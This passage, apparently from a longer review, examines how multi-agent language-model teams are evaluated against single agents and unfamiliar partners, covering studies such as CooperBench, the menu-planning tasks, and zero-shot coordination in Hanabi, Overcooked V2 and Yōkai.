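Later work suggests that the gap depends heavily on how the discussion is organised. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on hidden-profile tasks with a controller that directs the discussion. Each agent reports how likely it considers each option. The controller looks for patterns such as disagreement, repetition and early agreement with little evidence, and then asks an agent to challenge the leading answer, clarify its view or add a new fact. It chooses the agent that disagrees most with the group for a challenge or clarification, and the agent that has spoken least for a new fact.

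The steered teams did better than free discussion and sometimes beat a baseline in which every agent had all the facts. To check its choice of action, the controller can try every possible next step, generate the resulting messages and keep the best branch, which gives the team a more careful decision process and more computation than the baseline. Beating the baseline is therefore not evidence that hiding facts helps. The agents still have equal votes, but they no longer decide who speaks, so the results are weaker evidence about what equal partners manage by themselves.

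*Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks* (2026) extends this kind of test to newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent knows some of the facts behind a staffing decision, and the evaluator calculates the answer that follows from all of them. A group scores 0 if it ends at its initial average and 1 if it ends at the calculated answer. For example, if the group starts at an average of 10 staff, the facts imply 20 and the group ends at 16, it scores 0.6. This score can reflect partial pooling of the facts, which a vote for one of three options cannot. Some facts also interact. One contract appears twice, so a group that shares every fact but counts that contract twice still gets the wrong answer.

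### A solo agent that gets only one try

The single agent can also have an unfair disadvantage. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026), two copies of a model plan a menu for two guests. Each agent sees part of the ingredient stock and part of the guests' preferences, and they have six rounds to agree. One version of the task gives the preferences as numbers, and the other describes some of them in words. The menu is scored as a percentage of the best possible result, but it scores zero if it breaks a constraint, for instance by needing more ingredients than are in stock.

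The comparison is with a centralised baseline, one agent that receives all the information already merged and decides in a single round. These are the scores without calculation tools, from 60 tasks in each version:

| Model | Numbers, pair | Numbers, one agent | Descriptions, pair | Descriptions, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.6 | 96.7 | 56.0 | 90.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 88.4 | 97.4 | 78.5 | 92.5 |
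| GLM-4.7 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 34.6 | 90.0 | 38.3 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.1 | 94.6 | 28.2 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 18.1 |

As in the mazes, a strong model lost almost nothing in a pair when the task was simple and well defined, while GPT-4.1 mini was near-perfect alone but failed almost completely in a pair. Descriptions were harder to share than numbers. GPT-5.1 lost about 35 points with descriptions, almost entirely because only 60% of its pairs produced a valid menu. The valid menus averaged about 93.

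Qwen3-32B has one of the smallest collaboration gaps on the numerical tasks, at six points, but only because it could hardly do them alone. Its solo score was 10.9, so it couldn't lose more than that. The gap therefore can't be interpreted without the solo score, and ranking models by gap alone would put some very weak ones near the top.

Wang and colleagues also had teams of three divide up a list of jobs. One agent led each team and made the final decision, so the agents were not equals, but the results show what can go wrong with a baseline. With a solver and a calculator available, GPT-4.1 mini's teams scored 68.0 and the single agent scored 44.8, so splitting up the information appeared to add 23 points.

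Wang and colleagues suspected that the team had benefited from being able to discuss and correct a bad plan. To test this, they gave every member all the facts and let the team discuss as before. The score rose to 96.3, which showed that splitting the facts among the members had lowered the team's score by 28 points. The split had seemed to help only because the single agent was limited to one round. With GPT-5.1, the same change raised the team's score from 76.1 to 99.1. The single agent scored 93.4, so the one-round baseline was much less misleading for this model.

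Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that deliberation helps, but the extra rounds may help whether or not other agents are involved. Testing a single agent with all the facts and six rounds to revise its own plan would show which explanation is right. The maze study came closer to this test because its solo agents could review their answers once.

### Choosing a fair baseline

The solo agent should have the same tools, the same chances to revise and a similar token budget. A team of four that writes for ten rounds uses far more computation than one agent that answers once, and the extra computation can hide the performance lost by working together. Evaluators who can't match the budgets should report both. The team and the solo agent should also attempt the same tasks, so that the evaluator can compare them task by task. Davidson and colleagues used fixed random seeds so that every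 model faced the same mazes. With 100 attempts on each side and success rates near 50%, an unpaired comparison can't distinguish a difference of less than about 14 points from chance.

Mixed teams have no single baseline. The o3 and GPT-4.1 mini pair that scored 0.77 was 0.38 higher than two minis and 0.11 lower than two o3s. The first comparison matters to someone who has to work with the weaker model, and the second to someone who could use o3 for both roles. A team of different models should at least be compared with its best member working alone, because the average of the members' solo scores would be too easy to beat.

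Giving one agent all the information sometimes defeats the purpose of the test. In PAC-BENCH, an agent that held both owners' secrets could find the best schedule immediately, but no team that followed the privacy rules could do the same. The single agent's score is useful only for checking that the task has a solution. A better comparison is the same team without the privacy rules, which Park and colleagues also ran.

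In other cases a single agent cannot do the task alone. The information may not fit in one model's context, or the task may require simultaneous actions in different places. If one partner is a person, the evaluator cannot combine their knowledge with the agent's in a single agent. The evaluator may still be able to calculate the best possible result, as the staffing and menu studies do. Comparing the team's result with that shows how far the team fell short but not why, since bad reasoning can lower the result as well as bad communication.

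For many practical tasks, one agent could have all the information, and the solo baseline then helps decide whether to use a team at all. In a study of 260 configurations on six benchmarks, *capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* reports that the single agent's score was the best predictor of whether adding agents would help or hurt. Above a certain solo score, more agents were unlikely to improve the result. This rule correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of the configurations used to check it on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The rule is not a reason to avoid teams when privacy or access rules prevent any one agent from having all the information, because the single agent that would do better can't be used.

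## Splitting a software project between two agents

The two maze agents had to cooperate because neither had the whole map, but most software work doesn't require cooperation. If a program needs two new features, one agent can usually write both, so adding a second helps only if the pair finishes sooner or writes better code.

### The CooperBench tasks

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built from 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents each add a feature to the same library. In one task, the first agent's feature keeps an image editable after it is saved, and the second agent's feature backs up any file that a save would overwrite. Both features require changes to the code that saves images.

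The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines. For every group of features, the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, so the features can always work together. But in 77% of the tasks, the two reference solutions conflict if each is written separately.

Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, which its partner cannot see. The agents can message each other at any time, in any words, and each may take up to 100 actions. Neither can overrule the other, so they are equal partners. At the end, the evaluation software merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if the merged code passes both features' tests. In the solo baseline, one agent gets both features.

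The merge can fail before any test runs. Git, the program that tracks versions of the code, reports a conflict when two agents have changed the same block of lines in different ways. If a standard merge doesn't lead to passing tests, the software tries keeping both agents' lines, then uses a small trained model to resolve any remaining conflicts.

These are the January 2026 results:

| Model | One agent (%) | Two copies (%) |
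|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 28.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 25.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3 | 4.6 |

Khatua and colleagues summarise the first two rows as a 25% success rate for pairs, around half the solo rate. Their counts are slightly better, with pairs keeping 58% of GPT-5's solo rate and 55% of Claude's. Pairs scored about 20 percentage points below single agents. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, perhaps partly because a single agent also fails most of the hardest tasks, so pairs cannot do much worse on them.

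On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if every extra agent adds another feature that has to pass, but the drop was larger than it would be if the features passed independently. In that case, 68.6% for two agents would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four.

The version of the paper for the COLM conference in October 2026 adds two results. Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of the best models failed about half the time, even on tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone. They also found that pairs of human developers solved 9 out of 10 tasks under the same constraints in which agents solved 3 out of 10, so the work can be split successfully.

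### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Khatua and colleagues also ran the pairs without messages to find out what the messages contributed. Most models had fewer merge conflicts when they could write to each other, but no model succeeded significantly more often. GPT-5 pairs passed 27.9% of tasks both with and without messages.

The merging procedure explains part of this. With only the standard merge, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4%. The automatic repairs then saved more of the pairs that had not talked, which erased the advantage. Messages helped prevent a problem that the evaluation software could often fix anyway. Under a stricter evaluation, messages would have helped GPT-5 and Claude, but not MiniMax.

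The repairs can't fix two pieces of code that merge cleanly but implement conflicting ideas of what the program should do. Khatua and colleagues give an example from Jinja, a library for filling in templates. Its "groupby" function sorts items into groups, for instance users by city. One agent had to add a setting for whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities, which by default they don't. The other had to add a setting that reverses the order of the groups. Both settings belong in the same few lines at the top of the function.

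The agents exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words in all, mostly about who would edit which lines. To avoid a conflict, the second agent included both settings in its version. But it reported the wrong default for the first setting, and its partner did not correct it. The task failed, although one short message about the default could have prevented the failure.

When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29.4% of pairs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file names. Khatua and colleagues conclude that agents can coordinate where they edit but not what they build. This is a fair description of the conversations, but the instructions encouraged that focus by telling agents to prevent any merge conflict and to give exact files and line numbers. The instructions also asked each agent to share its approach,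 but never told the pair to agree on defaults or other behaviour. Testing a prompt that did so would show how much of the problem lies with the models.

Agents in Minecraft also have trouble communicating details. MineCollab, introduced in *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025), has agents cook meals, craft items and construct buildings from blueprints. They can use 47 tools to act while they talk. According to *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks*, performance dropped by up to 15% when the agents had to spell out step-by-step plans. The drop is relative to other teams, so it measures the effect of detailed communication, not the gap between a team and a single agent.

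### The rerun with GPT-5.5

In May 2026, the CooperBench project reran the benchmark with GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness and published the results itself. In *docs*, a change to the project's code, the contributor ProKil (2026) added an early report on 50 of the tasks and set up the website that hosts the full results.

This time the equal partners shared a Git repository, so each could fetch the other's code and merge it before submitting. The project also tested a lead and a member. The lead plans the work and assigns tasks, the two agents share a task list and a folder, and the lead combines both features at the end. By this point the lead is a superior and not a partner. These are the results that CooperBench reports, with 95% intervals from the usual formula for a success rate:

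| Set-up | Passed | Rate (%) | Interval (%) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal partners sharing code | 329 of 645 | 51.0 | 47.2–54.9 | 3 min 26 s |
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 55.5 | 51.7–59.3 | 3 min 50 s |
| Lead and member | 390 of 636 | 61.3 | 57.5–65.1 | 4 min 23 s |
| Lead and member, no formal requests | 403 of 651 | 61.9 | 58.2–65.6 | 4 min 6 s |

The last row leaves out a system of formal requests and replies between the agents, which evidently wasn't needed.

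A single agent beat the equal partners by 4.5 points, plus or minus 5.4, so the difference may be due to chance. The lead and member beat a single agent by 5.8 points, plus or minus 5.4, which only just excludes zero. However, the lead's total leaves out 16 tasks. If those count as failures, the lead's rate is 59.8% and its advantage is 4.3 points, which is no longer clearly above zero. The evidence for the ten-point difference between the lead's team and the equal partners is much stronger.

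The true uncertainty is larger, because many tasks share a feature. A group of 12 features produces 66 pairs, and each feature appears in 11 of them, so a feature that the agent can't write causes 11 failures. A task-by-task comparison would probably reduce the uncertainty, and anyone can do one because the project has published the outcome of every task.

The order changes easily in smaller runs. In CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, the equal partners passed 28 of a fixed set of 50 tasks, and one agent passed 24. In the report on the full rerun, which lists the same two set-ups on a 50-task sample, one agent passed 27 and the equal partners passed 25.

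The results also depend on the harness. In mini-SWE-agent, a simpler coding harness, one agent passed 28 of 50 tasks, the lead and member passed 29, and the equal partners passed 20 of 48. CooperBench (2026) considers the lead's advantage over the single agent to be within the noise, and the lead's team passed only half the tasks when rerun unchanged. The evidence that a lead improves on a single agent therefore comes mostly from the Codex runs.

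### What the integrator added and what it cost

The lead helped because the two agents' changes had to be combined into one working program. The features overlap by design, and conflicts were common in every team. Under the new scoring rules, when two submissions conflict, the first agent's version must pass both sets of tests on its own. The lead's version can still pass because it is supposed to contain both features, whereas an equal partner's version often contains only its own feature.

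Sharing code caused a different failure among equals. In 32% of pairs, both agents submitted exactly the same code. Identical submissions are fine if the code contains both features, but CooperBench found that agents sometimes copied each other's work until only one feature was left.

The scoring rule also favors the first agent's work, even when the partners are equals. If their submissions conflict, the pair can still pass if the first agent has combined both features, but it fails if only the second agent has. At least 6% of pairs must have passed despite a conflict, because 51% passed and only 45% had clean or identical submissions. An earlier version of the rules accepted either agent's work. ProKil dropped this because the lead is responsible for integration, which makes sense for a lead and a member but not for equals. The equal partners' 51% may therefore be too low.

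In teams with a lead, the member typically finished after 2 minutes 12 seconds, and the lead then worked alone for about as long again, integrating the member's code with its own and rerunning the tests. Equal partners finished after about 2 minutes 39 seconds and 3 minutes 26 seconds, and neither waited for the other. Relying on the lead also carries a risk. In 87% of the lead teams' failures, the submitted code was so broken that no tests ran, compared with 72% of equal partners' failures.

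Neither kind of team saved much time. On the full benchmark, equal partners were 24 seconds faster than one agent, but the single agent ran on a busier machine. In the 50-task report, the single agent was fastest at 2 minutes 50 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 42 seconds for the equals and 3 minutes 56 seconds for the lead's team. The features are small, so much of the work is probably reading the existing code and running tests, which both agents have to do.

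Two agents also use more computation. Adding up the typical working times gives about 6 minutes of agent time for the equals and 6½ for the lead and member, compared with less than 4 for one agent. The lead's six extra points came with roughly 70% more agent time. A single agent might have gained as much by using that time to check its work or try again. Token counts would be a better measure, but they are missing for the Codex runs. In mini-SWE-agent, the lead's team cost about $3 per task, but there is no matching figure for one agent.

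### Did the models or the workflow cause the gap?

Between January and May, the gap between one agent and equal partners shrank from 20 points to less than 5. It would be easy to credit the newer model, but the project had also changed the harness, removed the 100-action limit, let the partners share code and replaced the merging rules. The 50-task report helps to separate these changes, because it includes GPT-5.5 pairs that could only send messages, as in January:

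| Set-up, GPT-5.5 in Codex | Tasks passed out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Equal partners, messages only | 13 |
| Lead and member, no shared folder | 15 |
| Lead and member, no task list | 20 |
| One agent | 24 |
| Equal partners sharing code | 28 |
| Lead and member, all features | 31 |

When they could only exchange messages, GPT-5.5 pairs passed 26% of the tasks, about half as many as a single GPT-5.5 agent. GPT-5 pairs had passed 28% of the full benchmark, but the stricter merging rules lowered the GPT-5.5 score. With the standard merge alone, GPT-5 pairs would have passed about 20%. Even so, a better model did not by itself close the gap between pairs and a single agent. When the GPT-5.5 partners could fetch each other's code, they passed more than twice as many tasks.

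This weakens the conclusion that the project's researchers drew in public. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (1 June 2026), Diyi Yang calls social intelligence the key bottleneck, and the article says the solution is to train agents to collaborate rather than prompt them better. The human pairs managed under the original constraints, which supports the idea that the models lack something. But GPT-5.5 reached 28 passes without extra training once it could see its partner's work, as programmers normally can, instead of relying on descriptions of it.

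The table also casts doubt on whether the lead's team did better because of the lead's authority. Without the shared folder, a lead and member passed 15 tasks, hardly more than equals with only messages. A lead that can't access the member's code has little to integrate. When both teams could share code, the lead's team passed only three more tasks than the equals, although the difference is clearer on the full benchmark. Some of that difference could come from the scoring rule or from how the teams shared code, since the lead's team used a folder and the equals used Git.

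The lead controlled the plan and had to produce one finished version, while the equals had neither role. The rules could require equals to make a single joint submission that both approve, without giving either agent control of the plan, and leave them to decide who merges the code. None of these runs tested that arrangement, so they do not show that equality itself caused the loss.

In the closest test, CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) had agents take turns. The second agent starts from the first agent's finished code, so it integrates the features because it goes second, not because it is in charge. Across 28 tasks, turn-taking never broke a feature that a single agent had got right, while splitting the work in parallel and merging it afterwards did so in 7. On 14 tasks with closely linked features, turn-taking passed 5, the same as a single agent, and parallel work passed 2.

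On those 14 tasks, passes rose further, from 5 to 8, when the first agent left behind a test of its own feature and the second had to keep that test passing. On another 14 tasks, where the second agent had not been breaking the first one's work, passes went from 9 to 8. These are single runs on few tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Taking turns also gives up the speed that was supposed to justify a second agent. In a small trial with independent parts, working in parallel took half as long.

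### Teams and single agents on the same budget

CooperBench gave the pair and the single agent the same tasks but different amounts of computation, as is common in such comparisons. *PACE* (2026) illustrates the problem with a made-up example. Three agents each answer a question, read their partners' messages and answer again. This takes 3,600 tokens, while one agent answering once takes 500. If the team scores ten points higher, the gain could come from the discussion, from having three tries, or from using 7.2 times as many tokens.

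When teams get no more computation than a single agent, they often no longer outperform it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of tokens for reasoning, not counting prompts and final answers. On questions that require several facts in sequence, single agents matched or beat the teams in all three model families. The paper cites studies from 2024 and 2025 that reached similar conclusions with equal computation.

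A message can't contain more information about the problem than its sender had, so an agent that relies on a partner's summary may lack information that a single agent, with everything in one context, would still have. This theoretical argument applies well to a question that fits in one context, but less well to long projects, where a single agent may lose track of what it has read or settle on a poor approach.

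Peers can do very well on such projects. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours for tasks such as speeding up code and writing formal proofs. Teams of ten had no manager or assigned roles, only a forum where members could post their findings. On 8 of 12 tasks, a team's average score was higher than that of the best of ten agents working separately for the same time. On a machine learning task, the scores were 79.0 for the team and 69.1 for the best separate agent.

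A smaller comparison on the same task tests one agent against two more directly. Doubling a single agent's time from 6 to 12 hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents that worked for 6 hours and shared their findings used the same number of agent-hours but raised the average by 5.4 points. They also did better than the better result of two agents working separately, so having a second try doesn't explain the whole gain.

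Putting one agent in charge of assigning the work made the teams of ten worse, though it helped the pairs in CooperBench. The likely reason is that the teams of ten don't have to merge their work. Every member works on the whole problem and the team's score is its best single submission, so one member's bad idea can't break another's solution. In CooperBench, the two halves have to run as one program, so either partner can ruin the result for both.

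## Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

In most of the team tests so far, a model worked with a copy of itself. Two copies may share a habit that other agents lack, such as always giving the column before the row, so their score can be a poor guide to how well the model would work with another developer's agent. The mixed pairs in the split mazes addressed part of this problem, but those agents could talk and agree on what their words meant. Most research on unfamiliar partners uses games in which the players can hardly communicate, so different habits do more damage.

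### Two levers

Suppose two players each pull one of two identical levers without seeing the other's choice. They earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing if they don't. A pair that practises together soon settles on one lever and scores 1 every time. Nothing favours either lever, so about half of such pairs settle on the left one and half on the right. If two players from different pairs then meet, the chance that they match is:

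0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

Each player has a perfect record with its own partner, yet does no better with a stranger than by tossing a coin.

An agent's self-play score is its average score when paired with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained with. The cross-play score is the average when separately developed agents play together, with each agent taking each role in turn. Here the self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is 0.5.

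*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game in which two players score only if they choose the same one of ten levers. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train with themselves always settle on one of the nine, so two strangers trained this way match only one time in nine. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that both can single out. The Other-Play training method finds this solution by randomly relabeling the game for each player during training, so that a preference for, say, the third lever no longer helps them match.

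Hu and colleagues call the general problem zero-shot coordination. Designers may agree beforehand on a method for building agents, but not on how to play a particular game, and their agents then play together without having practiced with each other. In the older problem of ad hoc teamwork, teammates can be built by any method, as when a robot joins an existing soccer team. The newcomer can usually learn about its teammates during play.

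Agreeing on a method does not always remove the arbitrary choices. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a lever game with two rounds. After a match in the first round, both players can repeat their choice or both can switch. The two rules are equally good under Other-Play, but if one player repeats and the other switches, they will not match in the second round.

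The easiest cross-play test pairs agents from separate runs of one training method. If those agents fail together, agents trained this way are unlikely to work with anyone else's. Success is weaker evidence that they would work with unfamiliar partners, because the paired agents share a training method.

### From Hanabi to Overcooked V2

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the cooperative card game Hanabi as a test for AI. Players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play the cards of each of five colours in order, for up to 25 points, and three mistakes end the game. Players have a limited number of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Because hints are scarce, good players give them extra meanings, such as "play this card now".

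Hu and colleagues trained twelve versions of a leading Hanabi agent, which averaged 23.97 points with their own partners but 2.52 with each other. The versions scored poorly together because they had attached different extra meanings to hints. For example, one agent hinted at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". A training change called Other-Play raised the average score between versions to 15.32, and combining it with another training change raised the score to 22.07.

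Later methods did even better. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Yōkai Learning Environment* that cross-play between runs is now nearly perfect in Hanabi, which leaves little room to measure progress. They propose replacing it with another card game, Yōkai, in which players take turns looking at hidden cards and moving them until each colour forms a connected group.

The cooking game Overcooked had a different weakness. In one of its kitchens, much of the drop in score with unfamiliar partners came from agents meeting unfamiliar situations rather than from incompatible conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found that agents in this kitchen scored 163 with the partners they had trained with and 59 with separately trained ones. They then retrained the agents, starting practice games from situations that had come up when separately trained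 agents played together. The scores rose to 184 and 140, even though separately trained agents never practised together.

In Overcooked V2, only one cook can see which dish to make. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In some layouts the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, which deducts 5 points. In others there is no button, but the cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play. In a third kind of layout, the informed cook has to demonstrate the recipe by starting the dish.

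### A cat, a dog and a light

Language models know what words and symbols usually mean to others, which could make them well suited to such games. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), isolated copies of the same model could often signal a target word to each other when they could write freely, but pairs of different models did consistently worse.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nine small games that each isolate one difficulty. In Cat & Dog, Alice sees an animal and Bob has to name it. Alice can signal by turning a light on or leaving it off, which loses no points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too. The pair gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also end the game, which earns the pair a point or less.

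Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Bob guesses and reads the light correctly with probability p, the signal earns on average:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

The signal earns more than 5 on average only if p is above 75%. Strangers have no agreed code, so p is about 50% and the signal earns nothing on average. Alice should therefore pay to remove the wall.

Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any code would be arbitrary but still turned the light on for a cat. GPT-5.2 interpreted "on" as the natural signal for a dog. Gemini used its code consistently and did well with a copy of itself, so self-play alone would not have revealed the problem.

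A model can also have trouble working with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases at first, but in about 5% when Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was the same model. It turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that played both roles. Some programs relied on alphabetical order and matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so they matched "cat" with "off". Even an agreed alphabetical rule would fail if one partner had the instructions in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

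Another game included one lever with a slightly higher reward than the rest and another marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the marked lever in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the one with the higher reward. Either rule works if both partners follow it.

One remedy was to instruct the models to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. They then consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog, but the same instruction made them too cautious in games where they could have developed a code during play.

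### Programs that play with strangers

Some of the same researchers reported a very different result on 30 November 2026. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models up to two hours to write a program that plays Overcooked V2, Yōkai or Hanabi. Each model worked in its developer's own coding harness and had a description of the rules, but no access to the internet or the game's source code. It was told to score well with independently written partners, but could test drafts only in self-play.

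Each model wrote six programs per game in separate sessions, with differently worded instructions. Chirra and colleagues then paired the programs and ran 1,024 games per pairing. The finished programs chose every move without further input from the language models.

These are the average scores in a simple Overcooked V2 layout with a recipe button. The first three rows come from Gessler and colleagues. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent to work with a varied population of partners.

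| Method or model | Self-play | Cross-play between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 154 | −55 |
| Other-Play | 122 | 4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 149 | 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 139 | 130 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 137 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 | 134 |

Agents trained with ordinary self-play score highest in self-play and lowest in cross-play. Pressing the button that shows the recipe loses points, so these agents use private signals instead, such as leaving an ingredient on a particular counter, which unfamiliar partners misread. One of GPT-6 Astra's programs presses the button when a new dish is due or when its partner adds the wrong ingredient. This lowers its score when it plays with a copy of itself, but it lets any partner read the recipe.

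The models' programs had the highest cross-play scores on all six layouts. They were less consistent where partners had to develop a code during play. On one such layout, Claude Opus 5's programs scored 209 in self-play but 120 in cross-play, where the best older method scored 23.

The programs for these layouts contain explicit rules for adapting to a partner. In one by GPT-6 Astra, the informed cook leaves a marker and records which ingredient its partner then uses. It repeats markers that worked and tries another if nothing happens. When the same program plays the other cook, it treats a changed marker during cooking as a sign that it is making the wrong dish. If a program by Claude Fable 5.1 can't read its partner's signals, it offers the partner an empty plate so that the partner, who knows the recipe, can choose the dish.

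In Yōkai with nine cards, pairs of people averaged 5.7 points in a version where players have to remember what they have seen. In cross-play, Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 6.9 and GPT-6 Astra's 6.5, while Other-Play scored zero. The human average comes from 25 games and has a standard error of half a point, so only Fable's lead over people is clearly larger than chance would explain. The programs also had an advantage because they could store every card they had seen, whereas people forget.

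### Hanabi with human-like partners

Results in Hanabi were more mixed, partly because Chirra and colleagues also used partners that follow human conventions. Two of these partners are bots from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), trained on more than 100,000 two-player games from a Hanabi website. Bots that only imitated the human players often played poorly in unfamiliar positions, and scored zero in 11% to 18% of games with a copy of themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained the bots further through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human style, which cut the share of zero scores to 0.1% or less. They keep the bots on a server so that developers can't train their own agents with them.

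The third partner, Will-Hanabi, is a bot that the Hanabi community built to follow a written set of conventions. Chirra and colleagues tested some models with and without a description of the basic conventions.

| Method or model | Self-play | Cross-play between runs | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-entropy training | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
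| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with conventions | 21.5 | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

High-entropy training rewards agents for keeping their play varied as they learn. Its row shows why cross-play between runs of one method is not enough. Agents from different runs play almost perfectly together but average less than a fifth of the available points with Will-Hanabi. Agents trained with Off-Belief Learning, which discourages them from reading hidden meanings into earlier moves, do nearly as badly with Will-Hanabi but play well with the bots trained on human games.

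The models' programs are weaker than the older methods in the first two columns and much stronger in the last. The written conventions brought Fable's programs close to the 21.1 that Will-Hanabi scores when playing with itself, but did not clearly help them with the bots trained on human games, possibly because the people in those games mixed basic conventions with more advanced ones.

The hybrid trains a neural network in self-play and also rewards it for choosing the same moves as GPT-6 Astra's program. It nearly matches the older methods in cross-play between runs and does better than they do when paired with either kind of human-like bot. The method shows that self-play can be useful in training if something else sets the conventions.

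### Why the result changed

Chirra and colleagues used newer models than Hayler and colleagues, and let the models revise their programs after trial games. To separate the effects of these changes, they also had three models write a program in a single reply, as in the earlier study. Even without revision, GPT-6 Astra's programs beat the strongest older method in all ten settings except Hanabi. Revision improved cross-play over a single reply in 25 of 30 comparisons.

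The gap between self-play and cross-play performance also depended on the instructions. When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise self-play performance alone, the more capable ones had larger gaps because they were better at finding private conventions. The usual instructions warned against such conventions, much like the remedy that Hayler and colleagues tried. That remedy had narrowed the gap for the older models' programs in only two games, so the warning probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

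Another possible explanation is that the models remembered the benchmarks. When Chirra and colleagues asked models to name the six Overcooked V2 layouts, GPT-6 Astra could not name any, but both Claude models they questioned named all six. The researchers therefore built two new layouts. In one, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 81 in self-play and 77 in cross-play, compared with 80 and 36 for ordinary self-play training. This makes it unlikely that the models simply remembered solutions. The models did know most of the Hanabi conventions before reading the description, but they applied them less reliably than they recited them.

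The newer study tested only programs, so it doesn't overturn the finding about models that choose each move themselves. Hayler and colleagues found that in Cat & Dog, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs that cooperated well in an Overcooked V2 layout built around the same dilemma. Writing a program gives a model time to consider many possible partners, which it may not do when it chooses one move at a time.

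### How unfamiliar the partners were

Programs written by different models also worked well together. In every Overcooked V2 and Yōkai setting, they scored higher than the best older method did in cross-play between separate runs. This is a harder test than pairing six programs by one model, but the partners were still similar. Their models had probably learned from much of the same text, and all received the same game description and advice about partners. An agent given different goals or instructions by its developer might be a much stranger partner.

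Six programs per model is also a small sample. They form 30 ordered pairings, and each program appears in ten of them, so one unusual program can noticeably change the average. Playing more games would make the results for those six programs more precise, but it would not show how a seventh would perform.

None of the programs can hold a conversation. They can leave an ingredient on a counter or give a Hanabi hint, but they can't ask what a partner meant or explain a mistake. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on tasks like the split mazes, where much depends on how partners describe things to each other. A model that writes good conventions into a program may still fail to notice a misunderstanding in a discussion.

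The human-like bots are also only a partial substitute for people. In two-player games, the bot's preferred move matched the human player's move 63% of the time, though a mismatch isn't necessarily an error, since several moves can be reasonable. All the games came from one website whose players follow one family of conventions, and a casual player who doesn't know those conventions would play differently. Dizdarević and colleagues consider direct play with people the ultimate validation of their bots, and Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their own scores as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people.

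## Testing agents with people as equal partners

Unlike a bot trained on human games, which plays the same way throughout, a person learns how a partner works during the first few tasks and may be tired or bored by the last. An evaluator therefore has to vary the order of the tasks. The evaluator also needs many participants, because people differ from one another and have preferences that no answer key contains. Someone who has solved a task alone can't attempt it afresh with an agent, so each participant needs different tasks in each condition.

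A good joint result may also be mostly the person's work. In the COMMA puzzles, scores rose sharply when a person replaced one of the two agents.

### Four comparisons

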